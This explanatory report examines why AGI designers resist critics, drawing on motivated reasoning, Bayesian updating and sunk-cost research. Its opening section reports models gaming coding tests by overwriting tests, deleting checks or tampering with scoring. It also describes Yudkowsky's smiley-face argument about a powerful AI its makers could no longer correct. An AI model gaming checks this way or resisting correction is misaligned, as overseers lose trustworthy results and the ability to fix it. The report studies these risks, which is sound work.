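# Why it is hard to persuade researchers to abandon a flawed AGI design: motivated reasoning and rationalisation

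## What does it mean to abandon an AGI design, and why might a designer resist?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can. An AGI design is a proposal for how to build such a machine, including the goal its builders train or program it to pursue. Critics have objected to some of these designs on the grounds that the machine, once powerful, would not do what its makers want. Designers often reply that the design already deals with this problem. Critics sometimes attribute that reply to attachment, because the designer has worked on the idea for years and does not want it to be wrong. But the designer may simply disagree, and may be right.

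In this report, a flawed design is one that would not reliably do what its makers intend once it is powerful. Critics and designers usually disagree about whether a particular design is flawed, so nobody can start by assuming that the critic is right and the designer is avoiding the truth.

### How a well-meant design can go wrong

Suppose a company wants a model that writes correct programs. Its staff cannot read every program the model produces, so they run automatic tests and reward the model whenever the tests pass. At first the programs that pass are also correct, but then the model finds easier ways to pass. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists several that earlier researchers had recorded: models earned passing scores without a correct solution by overwriting the tests, deleting the checks inside them, tampering with the scoring function or making the program quit early.

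Researchers call this reward hacking when a model learns it during training. They use the more general term, specification gaming, when a finished model exploits a flaw in how its task was specified. This can also happen outside programming, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for it in eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

The staff in the example meant no harm. They wrote down a proxy for what they wanted, and the two diverged once the model was optimised for the proxy. In a coding model, this is a nuisance that an engineer can catch and fix. The worry about AGI designs is that the same mismatch might arise in a system too capable for its makers to correct.

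### Yudkowsky's argument about mistaken belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this worry the subject of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he drafted in 2006 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had already abandoned an earlier AGI approach of his own. He begins the chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

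His evidence for this is the field's history of large promises and poor delivery. He argues that difficulty alone does not explain that history, because building a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, yet astronomers have no reputation for promising stars and failing to deliver them. An explanation must also account for how easily people come to think they know what an AI design will do.

Yudkowsky then compares two kinds of builder. A civil engineer needs only one bridge design that she understands well enough to predict, with a margin for error, that it will hold a 30-ton lorry. She doesn't need to be able to predict this for every possible structure. An alchemist who expects a series of reagents to turn lead into gold knows why he wants gold, but can't explain why the reagents should produce it. Yudkowsky fears that AGI will come from builders like the alchemist, who would pile up working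 algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, and would believe the result will be friendly without a clear picture of what makes it so. In his view, people can survive their ignorance if they recognise it, but mistakenly believing that an AI will be friendly leads to catastrophe, because someone who believes this will switch it on.

Yudkowsky divides the possible mistakes roughly into philosophical failures, in which the builders aim at the wrong thing and even success would help nobody, and technical failures, in which they misunderstand their own code. His example of a philosophical failure is a programmer who builds a favourite political system into a machine, as sincerely as the first communists expected their revolution to make workers happier. He insists that people who cause a great catastrophe need not be wicked or unusually stupid.

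Yudkowsky's example of the technical kind was a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that machines should first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what the machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded for human happiness and penalised for human unhappiness. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, and whether a superintelligence with that network for its values would fill the galaxy with such pictures.

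While the machine is still weak, it can get smiles only by doing things that please people, so every trial looks like a success. The easier method comes within reach only once the machine is powerful and its makers can no longer change it without its consent. A designer who watches a prototype behave well is therefore looking at real evidence, and the critic is asking him to discount it because of a change that has not happened yet, a request he could decline in good faith.

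Hibbard declined it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky held that a machine acts on the values in its code, even when they differ from what the programmer meant.

The chapter offers little evidence about designers in general because it argues by analogy and thought experiment. Its best-known illustration is an army neural network that was supposed to spot tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, and Yudkowsky himself says the story may be apocryphal. He does make a good case that sincere and able people could build a flawed design while believing it safe. We would need evidence from psychology and history to know how often designers hold such a belief and whether wishful thinking contributes to it.

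### Four things a critic may want

A critic who asks a designer to give up a design may want several different things. The critic may want the designer to admit openly that an objection is fair and that he has no good answer yet. Or the critic may want him to become less confident that the design is safe. This is belief revision, and nobody else can observe it directly. A designer may concede a point out of politeness without changing his mind, or he may come to doubt the design privately while defending it to the people who fund it.

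The other two change what the designer does. He can replace the part of the design that the objection applies to, or he can stop work on the design altogether. Stopping is abandonment in the strict sense, but even this may be less than the critic hoped for, since a researcher who drops one AGI design can start on another the following week.

Any of these can happen without the rest. By 2004, for example, Hibbard had changed his design to a two-layer model, which Yudkowsky describes in a footnote. People's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognises then rewards its actions. But two years later, Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face objection outright.

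The opposite combination is at least as important. A designer can accept that an objection is serious and still carry on. He may expect to repair the flaw before the system becomes powerful, think that a rival would otherwise build something worse, or judge the benefits to be worth the risk. These may be bad reasons, but he already understands the objection, so stating it better will not change his mind. A critic who complains that a designer "would not listen" should say which of the four changes he was hoping for.

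### Why a designer might resist

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. The standard account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that people with the second wish search their memories for facts and rules that would support the conclusion, but accept it only if they can put together a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that with a different wish they might have built an equally respectable case for the opposite view.

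If Kunda is right, a biased designer will not sound biased to himself or to anyone else, because he will have arguments, and some of them may be good. Critics tend to forget that, on her account, people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and will sometimes accept an unwelcome conclusion if the argument for it is strong enough. How well the experiments on biased weighing of evidence support this account is a separate question.

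Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, follow the usual practice of reserving the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the wish for a particular answer is strong and outweighs the wish for an accurate one. Every designer wants his design to work, so a definition that required only such a wish would cover all design work and be useless. Anyone who accuses a designer of motivated reasoning therefore needs evidence that this wish outweighed his wish for accuracy, beyond the fact that he had something to lose.

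Rationalisation means inventing reasons for a conclusion or choice that a person has already settled on other grounds. Yudkowsky gives the example of biologists before the 1960s who expected natural selection to produce pleasant results and thought up elaborate reasons why it would. Their predictions failed because their hopes had no influence on how natural selection works. A designer rationalises in the same way if he is certain that his system will be benevolent and only then looks for a mechanism that would make it so.

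A sunk cost is time, money or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. It should not affect a decision about what to do next, but people may let it. The idea is easy to misapply. Yudkowsky describes a nightmare scenario in which the field has a stock of powerful techniques that cannot yield a friendly AI unless researchers redo three decades of work from scratch. The three decades already spent are a sunk cost, but the decades of rebuilding are still ahead, so a researcher who balks at them has a relevant reason to hesitate, even if he weighs it badly.

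Identity threat is the discomfort a person feels at evidence that would lower his view of himself or his standing in a group. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for his health. The news may upset him because it spoils a pleasure, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who he is. They suggest that motivated reasoning becomes more likely the more central a belief is to someone's idea of himself, but they leave open whether identity explains every case. A researcher whose name is attached to one architecture has more at stake than a coffee drinker. Whether such researchers reason worse about their own designs is an empirical question that the example doesn't settle.

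### How far should an objection move a designer?

To say that somebody has resisted an objection too much, one needs some idea of how much it ought to have moved him. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for changing a belief in the light of evidence, supplies one. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry on a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, states it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

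The prior odds are the odds a person gives before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the ones he should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take a designer who gives odds of 9 to 1 that his design is safe, which is a probability of 90%. A competent critic studies the design and finds an objection that the designer cannot answer. Suppose that critics find objections of this kind in 20% of safe designs and 80% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 20/80, or 1/4, and

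9/1 × 1/4 = 9/4

Odds of 9 to 4 mean a probability of 9/13, or about 69%, that the design is safe. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such designs, 90 are safe and 10 are not. The critic finds an objection to 18 of the safe ones and 8 of the unsafe ones, so 18 of the 26 designs that draw an objection are safe.

This designer has done everything the rule requires and still thinks his design is probably safe. A critic who expected him to concede would be wrong to conclude that he was not reasoning. But a 31% chance of failure is very large for a machine that its makers could not correct afterwards, so he may have good reason to stop work on a design he believes is probably safe.

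The same arithmetic shows how wishful thinking could distort the designer's judgment. If he persuades himself that critics find such objections almost as often in safe designs as in unsafe ones, making the ratio 9/10, his odds fall only to 8.1 to 1 and his confidence is still 89%. A colleague who accepts the ratio of 1/4 but had good grounds for starting at 99 to 1 ends at about 25 to 1, or 96%. Neither has moved much, so they look alike to an observer, even though only the designer has misjudged the evidence.

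### The question in late 2026

In 2006 the argument was about machines that nobody knew how to build. By late 2026 companies are training highly capable systems, and the argument is about what they should do next. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped found modern AI, said that the companies do not really know how to deal with misalignment, meaning AI systems that do things that are bad for people. He wants them to stop developing ever more capable models. His interviewer said that many employees of the AI company Anthropic had just become rich through its stock market listing, and that these researchers nonetheless acknowledge they might be building something like a doomsday device. If that description is fair, they have made the first of the four changes but not the last. They also have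 a financial interest in the outcome, which is a simpler motive than sunk cost or wounded identity.

Critics can be wrong too, and they have motives of their own. A critic may misread a design, or attack a weaker version than the designer has in mind. Hibbard complained, in a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of his idea. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. Someone who has warned of disaster for years has a reputation that depends on the warning, just as a designer's may depend on the design. Bengio is both a critic and a designer. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a different way of training AI, which he hopes will avoid reward hacking, and he will have to answer objections to that design.

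## How does motivated reasoning work, and how good is the evidence for it?

By the 1970s, psychologists had published many experiments in which people seemed to believe whatever suited them. Critics replied that people could have reached the same conclusions by reasoning from what they already believed, whatever they wanted to be true. A student who blames the exam for a bad mark may want to protect his pride, but if he has always done well before, the exam is the more likely cause. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had not explained how a wish could change a conclusion, which she tried to do in her 1990 article.

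### How a wish changes a conclusion

Kunda starts with people who only want to be right. Experimenters can create that wish by making mistakes matter more, for instance by warning people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people this warning before they read the evidence in a simulated murder trial, their judgments of guilt depended less on which evidence they read first. The warning had no effect on people who received it after reading the evidence, even though they had not yet given a verdict.

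Wanting to be right helps people only if they have a better method than the one they would have used anyway and know that it is better. In one experiment that Kunda cites, people who expected to have to justify their predictions thought harder than others, which led them to give more weight to irrelevant information.

A person who wants a particular answer may still think hard, but the wish affects what comes to mind. Kunda, Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong led some people to believe that introversion was desirable and others to believe that extraversion was. They then asked everyone for memories of their own behaviour. People led to value introversion came up with introverted memories first, and produced more of them. In a companion study, people led to value introversion were also quicker to recall introverted behaviour and slower to recall extraverted behaviour.

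People can also build new beliefs from what they remember. Someone who hopes to do well at university may develop a theory of why his personality leads to academic success. Kunda argues that he still needs a reasonable-looking case, because wishes usually change beliefs only slightly. Extraverts who had learned to value introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as "very enjoyable" and "exciting". Those people later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, while people who had not had to praise it rated it at about −0.45.

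An AGI designer could reason the way the extravert does. He wants his design to be safe, so when a critic objects, he thinks of the prototypes that behaved well before he thinks of the ones that did not. He may then build a theory of why the objection does not apply to systems like his. The need for a reasonable-looking case restrains him only as far as the evidence is clear. Unlike the extravert, who has a lifetime of parties to remember, the designer is predicting the behaviour of a machine more powerful than any he has run, so this need may not restrain him much.

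### Two classic experiments

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on how people treat evidence they dislike. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) gives its procedure and figures in full. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion.

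The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Lord, Ross and Lepper called this biased assimilation. Reading the same mixed evidence also appeared to make the two groups disagree more. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

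A less famous part of the results fits Kunda's account rather well. The students first saw only a card with a study's result, and both groups reported moving toward it. Supporters who read that the death penalty does not deter murder reported a shift of 0.7 points against it. They then read about the study's method, criticisms of it and the researchers' replies, and reported that this fuller material shifted them 0.7 points the other way. They apparently needed something to find fault with before they could set the result aside.

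In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for evidence. In one experiment, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted on the decision research blog Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

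In their better-known experiment, which Decision Science News also describes, Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would change colour, but the strip was ordinary paper and never did. Some people believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those getting bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished.

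### What uneven scrutiny costs

Waiting a little longer for a better result, or looking harder for flaws in an unwelcome study, seems harmless in any single case. Bayes' rule shows how the cases add up. Take the designer who gives odds of 9 to 1 that his design is safe, and suppose that six independent findings arrive over several years. Three favour the design, with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, and three count against it just as strongly, with a ratio of 1/4 each. If he weighs them fairly, he ends where he began:

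9/1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 9/1

Suppose instead that he accepts the welcome findings at face value and goes through the unwelcome ones line by line. Each time he finds some weakness, and he decides to count the finding as 1/2 instead of 1/4:

9/1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 72/1

Although the evidence was evenly balanced, his confidence has risen from 90% to almost 99%, so his estimate of the chance of failure has fallen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 73. He took every finding into account, and each adverse one lowered his confidence when it arrived, so he can truthfully say that he takes criticism seriously.

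The same habit can keep a designer confident even when the record is clearly bad. With six adverse findings and three favourable ones, fair weighing lowers the odds that the design is safe to 9 to 64, or a 12% chance. The designer who counts each adverse finding as 1/2 is still at 9 to 1. A critic can make the same mistake in reverse. If he starts at 1 to 9 and halves the strength of each favourable finding in the original set of six, he ends at 1 to 72.

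These sums assume that 1/4 was the right figure. If the weaknesses the designer found are real, 1/2 could be a fair reading of those three studies. His mistake would then be never looking for similar weaknesses in the other three. Uneven scrutiny is hard to detect by arguing with him, because each of his criticisms may be sound.

### The same pattern without a motive

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that the usual experimental designs often cannot show that people's wishes cause them to scrutinise evidence unevenly. In one common design, experimenters describe the same study method to everyone but vary whether the study reached a politically welcome conclusion. In another, they vary which party endorses a piece of information. Either change alters more than whether people like what they read, because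 people usually also have reason to think an unwelcome conclusion false and to distrust a party they dislike.

Even a designer with no preference about the answer can have reason to trust a study less when it contradicts him. Suppose he gives odds of 9 to 1 that his design is safe, and a team he has never heard of publishes a study of it. He thinks the team is equally likely to be competent, in which case its verdict will be right 90% of the time, or incompetent, in which case its verdict is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, he should put the chance that the team is competent at 62% if it reports that the design is safe, but at 26% if it uses the same method and reports that the design is unsafe.

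So a perfectly fair reader would also appear to show biased assimilation. We can't tell from the ratings of the two death penalty studies whether the students were protecting a cherished view or judging unfamiliar research by what they already believed. The saliva test has a similar weakness, because a person who feels well has some reason to doubt a strip that suggests he is ill.

The unwelcome study should still lower this fair reader's confidence that the design is safe from 90% to 79%, even though he suspects that the team is incompetent. Reading one study of each kind would leave him at 90%, where he started. But the students in 1979 said that reading one study on each side had made their views more extreme, which looks harder to excuse.

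Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In their example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the better player. Neither has reasoned badly. They disagree because their background beliefs about who is playing white change what the evidence implies.

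Jern and colleagues then built a similar model of the death penalty experiment. Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters murder, and 80% likely that the experts disagree with her. She assumes that studies usually give the right answer when the expert consensus is correct. When the consensus is wrong, researchers are biased towards it and against the facts, so a study could support either side. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, the conflict makes her more confident that she is right. In the model, her belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob holds the opposite views on both points, and his belief in deterrence falls from 20% to about 12%.

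Jern and colleagues say only that the experiment cannot rule out that the Stanford students reasoned like this. When they assigned random probabilities to models of this kind, beliefs diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of cases, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of numbers.

An AGI designer could be in Alice's position. If he believes that his field is prejudiced against his approach, mixed results might rationally strengthen his confidence in it. But he would also need good grounds for believing in the prejudice, and he could have formed that belief through wishful thinking long before the results came in. His conclusion could therefore depend on motivated reasoning even if he updated on the results as a Bayesian should.

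### Does unwelcome evidence backfire?

The 1979 experiment encouraged the idea that opposing evidence can make people's views more extreme. If so, a critic who presents evidence against a design may only harden the designer's view. Political scientists call this the backfire effect, or backlash.

Guess and Coppock tested this by rerunning the experiment in 2014 with 118 people online, using the same format and question wordings. Their results matched the original closely:

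| Points on the −8 to 8 scale | Lord, Ross and Lepper, 48 people | Guess and Coppock, 118 people |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters: how much better conducted they thought the study finding deterrence | 3.1 | 3.24 |
| Opponents: the same | −1.8 | −2.81 |
| Supporters: how much more convincing they found it | 3.2 | 4.10 |
| Opponents: the same | −2.2 | −2.22 |
| Supporters: how far they said they had moved towards capital punishment | 1.5 | 2.58 |
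| Opponents: the same | −1.7 | −3.06 |

Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the original conclusion, because the experiment had no control group. Everyone read the same mixed evidence, so there was no way to tell how it had affected them. The last two rows also depend on people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Several other teams reran the experiment but measured attitudes before and after instead, and according to Guess and Coppock, none found that attitudes had polarised.

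The rerun was part of a larger experiment in which Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence on each side. People's views moved towards the evidence, whatever they had believed at the start. Each report that the death penalty fails to deter murder lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each report that it does deter murder raised liberals' belief by 0.3 points.

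The pattern was similar in an experiment on the minimum wage with more than a thousand people. Once the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers and backgrounds, a video arguing against a higher minimum wage lowered Democrats' preferred minimum by about $1.38, and a video arguing for a higher one raised Republicans' by about 80 cents. Across these two experiments and a third on gun control, the only hint of backlash came from people who cared little about gun control, and it disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

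Earlier work had suggested the same. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that people only occasionally move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Brendan Nyhan, whose research with Jason Reifler did much to popularise the backfire effect, argued in 2021 that it does not explain why political misperceptions last.

Judging by these experiments, an objection may lower a designer's confidence a little even when he sincerely calls it weak. A critic who relies on what designers say about the evidence, or about how much their views have changed, will see resistance even where they have revised their beliefs somewhat.

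### Isolating the wish

To show that a wish affects belief, an experimenter needs evidence that a fair reader would ignore. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) produced such evidence by asking people factual questions with numerical answers, such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher than their guess, or one saying that it was lower. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants had to estimate the probability that it came from True News.

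Someone who honestly gives the midpoint of his beliefs thinks the true answer is equally likely to be higher or lower than his guess. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and he can learn nothing about the source from either message. This holds however strong his opinions are, because the message only compares the answer with his own guess. If he trusts "higher" more than "lower", his prior belief about the murder rate cannot be the reason.

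Thaler ran the test on nine political topics in 2018 and kept the 987 people who passed his checks of attention and understanding. His main analysis left out those who favoured neither party. The others thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party than when it did not. The standard error was only 0.6 points. The difference appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. People showed a similar bias about their own performance in the experiment. More accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus, so they had a small incentive to be fair.

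They also trusted false messages more than true ones, by 6 points. This can happen because, if a Republican has already guessed too high on the murder rate, the false message says the rate is higher still. Thaler registered his main predictions before repeating the experiment with new people a year later, and the results held up.

Some doubt remains because a person might answer the first question hastily, then think again when he sees the message and recall better reasons for his party's view. In that case, the midpoint he reported would not have been his real one. Thaler could not exclude every version of this. But people spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average, so there is no sign that they thought longer about the ones they liked.

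Earlier experiments that tried to isolate the effect of motive had mixed results. Thaler lists three in which people learned more from good news than from bad, and five in which they did not. These experiments gave people real but partial information. People tend to respond too weakly to such information whether they like it or not, and Thaler thinks this hid the smaller effect of motive. His own experiment avoids the problem by using messages that carry no information. But because participants were given no arguments, it cannot show how far a good argument would have reduced the bias.

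### Are better reasoners more biased?

If people argue for the conclusions they want, as lawyers argue for their clients, clever people might be better at it. Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a version of this idea, which they called "motivated numeracy". If they are right, AGI designers might be especially good at rationalising a flawed design, because they are unusually good with numbers.

Kahan's team asked people to interpret a small table of results that was easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an invented example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A hasty reader compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime. The correct comparison is between proportions, and it favours gun control, because crime rose in 75%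 of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it.

Some of Kahan's participants saw a table about gun control and others saw one about a skin cream. People who scored well on a numeracy test read the skin cream table more accurately than others did, but they read the gun control table more accurately only when the right answer suited their politics. Political disagreement about what the gun control table showed was therefore greatest among the most numerate.

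*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports that later attempts to repeat this mostly failed, with one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and a colleague had blamed such failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original number, from a nationally representative American panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. The new study used the same numbers in the table and tested five political topics.

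More numerate people read the table more accurately, by the same margin whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, less numerate people even appeared more biased. They were 19 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited them, while the gap among the more numerate was about 2 points and could easily have been chance. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) also linked greater numeracy to less lopsided judgments of two fictitious studies, but its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy reduces the influence of people's own attitudes.

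Motivated reasoning still has experimental support despite the failure of motivated numeracy. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Controlling for people's prior beliefs about the topic reduced the gap only to about 8 points. There is therefore little reason to suppose that a brilliant designer must be especially good at fooling himself, but being good with numbers did not remove the bias either.

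### How large is the effect?

A more recent test found no effect of motive on how people used new evidence. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, first repeated an experiment by Jern's team, using 314 participants. Participants had to work out which of two types of disease a patient had. They saw how common each disease was and then received two conflicting test results. In one condition the results should have made people more confident of whatever they had believed at the start. About 45% became more confident, compared with 31% in a control group. On average, though, people changed their beliefs much less than an ideal reasoner would have, so they polarised too little.

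In the second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues gave half of their 1,206 participants a motive. These participants read about a problem in their home state, such as an acidic lake, and learned that one possible cause would be expensive to fix and would raise their taxes by 5%. They rated the problem as more relevant to them than the other half did, so they had noticed the cost. But the threat of higher taxes had no detectable effect on how they revised their beliefs after seeing the test results. A computer model without motivated reasoning also fitted their answers better than models with it.

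Thaler and Stagnaro's team found a bias and Gelpí's team did not, perhaps because an imaginary tax rise motivates people much less than years of party loyalty. When the better political experiments find a bias, it is about 9 percentage points, although one figure measures trust in a message and the other measures correct answers. Neither effect is nearly large enough to make evidence useless.

A bias of this size can still matter if it recurs. Thaler's participants put the chance that a message was true at about 62% when it suited them and 53% when it did not, so the odds differed by a factor of about 1.45. Suppose the designer with three findings for his design and three against it tilts each pair by that factor, instead of the factor of 2 used earlier. He ends with odds of about 27 to 1 against failure, instead of 72 to 1. His estimate of the chance of failure still falls from 1 in 10 to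 about 1 in 28, although the evidence should not have changed it.

That figure is only a guess at the order of magnitude. The people in these experiments spent seconds or minutes on each question, but a designer has years to remember selectively, and Thaler notes that experiments have found motivated memory more consistently than motivated use of new information. On the other hand, a designer faces technical arguments, which may leave him less room for motivated reasoning than a bare "higher" or "lower" does. The participants were also judging crime rates, taxes and invented diseases rather than something they had built.

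## Do sunk costs and professional identity keep researchers attached to a design?

Unlike the people in those experiments, a designer is judging his own work. He has usually put years into it, and his colleagues may know him mainly for it. He might be unwilling to accept that those years were wasted, or to give up his identity as the person who was right about this approach. Psychologists have tested both explanations, and some of their most famous results have held up badly.

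### What past spending should count for

Economists teach that a decision should depend only on the costs still to come and on what they are likely to buy. Suppose a laboratory has spent $40 million on an AGI design. Finishing it will cost another $10 million, and there is a 20% chance that it will work, in which case it will be worth $100 million. A new design would cost $25 million from scratch and has a 60% chance of producing the same result. In millions of dollars, the expected gains are:

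old design: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

new design: 0.6 × 100 − 25 = 35

The laboratory should switch. The $40 million is gone whichever design the director chooses, so switching does not throw it away. If he subtracts it from both lines, they become −$30 million and −$5 million, and the new design is still $25 million ahead.

Past work does matter when it lowers the cost of finishing. If the old design has a 50% chance of working, finishing it is worth $40 million, which is more than the new one is worth. Starting it would still have been a poor choice, because the full cost of $50 million equalled the expected return. Northcraft (1986) makes the same point about projects with large start-up costs, where a small final payment often brings a large return even if the project never recovers its total cost. A designer who says "we have come too far to stop" may therefore be making a mistake about sunk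 costs, or may be pointing out that most of the cost has already been paid.

These sums leave out harm. If a flawed design could do irreversible damage, that damage is a future cost, and it counts in full however little money the project still needs.

### The half-built aeroplane

The best-known test of whether people follow the rule concerns a research project. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling one that is much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the budget to finish its plane. Other students read that the company had not started work on such a plane, and that an employee proposed spending its last $1 million of research funds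 on one, despite the same superior rival. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

The difference between the two groups may not be a sunk-cost error, because they did not face the same choice. For $1 million, the first group would get a plane that had cost $10 million to develop, while the second would get one that had cost $1 million. Arkes and Blumer saw the problem and ran the second version again with the price raised to $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed. But these students had to pay $10 million for what the first group could have for $1 million. Unless the rival's plane makes both planes worthless, finishing is a much better bargain than starting, and a sensible student could agree to finish but decline to start.

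Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially. People with a nearly finished plane put the chance at 41% on average, and people starting afresh put it at 34%. This finding would matter a good deal for AGI designers if it held up. Suppose the old design in the earlier example has a 40% chance of working, so that finishing it is worth 30 and the laboratory should switch. If the designer's years of work have raised his estimate to 47%, finishing seems to be worth 37, and he will carry on even if he follows the economists' rule. But the study again compared a $10 million plane with a $1 million one, and the difference in estimates was barely statistically significant. Arkes and Blumer also could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue.

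Their theatre experiment is cleaner. A university box office randomly charged buyers of a $15 season ticket either the full price, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, those who paid in full used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with about 3.3 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed reliably. With only 54 customers, this is modest evidence, and it suggests that the pull of a single payment fades within months. A designer invests more work every working day, so the pull of that investment may not fade in the same way.

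Another of Arkes and Blumer's problems has often been used as evidence, but it deserves less trust. Students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy the cheaper one more. More than half (33 of 61) chose the expensive one. But in a version where the student had won a free trip and could pick either, 44 of 86 still chose the expensive one. Nobody in that version had paid anything, so sunk cost cannot explain their choice. Perhaps they assumed that a more expensive trip must be better. The same doubt applies to the finding that economics students, who had studied sunk costs that term, did no better than psychology students, because it also used the ski trip problem.

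In a later study that gives better evidence, *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. About 23% kept the worse ticket. People tend to overvalue whatever they own, but this explained only about a third of the effect. So a minority of people do hold on to what they have worked for, even when a clearly better option is available.

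The evidence for a sunk cost effect is less settled for mental effort, which is a designer's main investment. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier finding that people stuck with a choice that had taken more mental work, and then a series of direct replications that failed to find the effect. Psychologists still disagree about whether it exists.

### Why stopping feels like waste

Arkes and Blumer think people keep going because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted the earlier money. They asked students to imagine owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on new equipment. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers to sell them a press for $10,000 that works 50% faster than the company's own at half the running cost. 77% of students would buy the press if the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, but only 53% would if it had gone on a new press. A designer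 who has just finished an architecture when he learns of a better one is in much the same position as the owner with the new press.

*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes and reproduced the results of two. In one of the two, participants rated avoiding waste as the most important reason for their choice. "You have wasted ten years" is therefore about the hardest form of an objection for a designer to accept. The designer can agree more easily if the critic can honestly name something from those ten years that will be useful elsewhere.

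People who understand the sunk cost effect can also exploit it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. He reckoned that by the time opponents challenged the licences, there would be so much steel and concrete in the ground that nobody sane would stop the work.

### Responsibility for a failing choice

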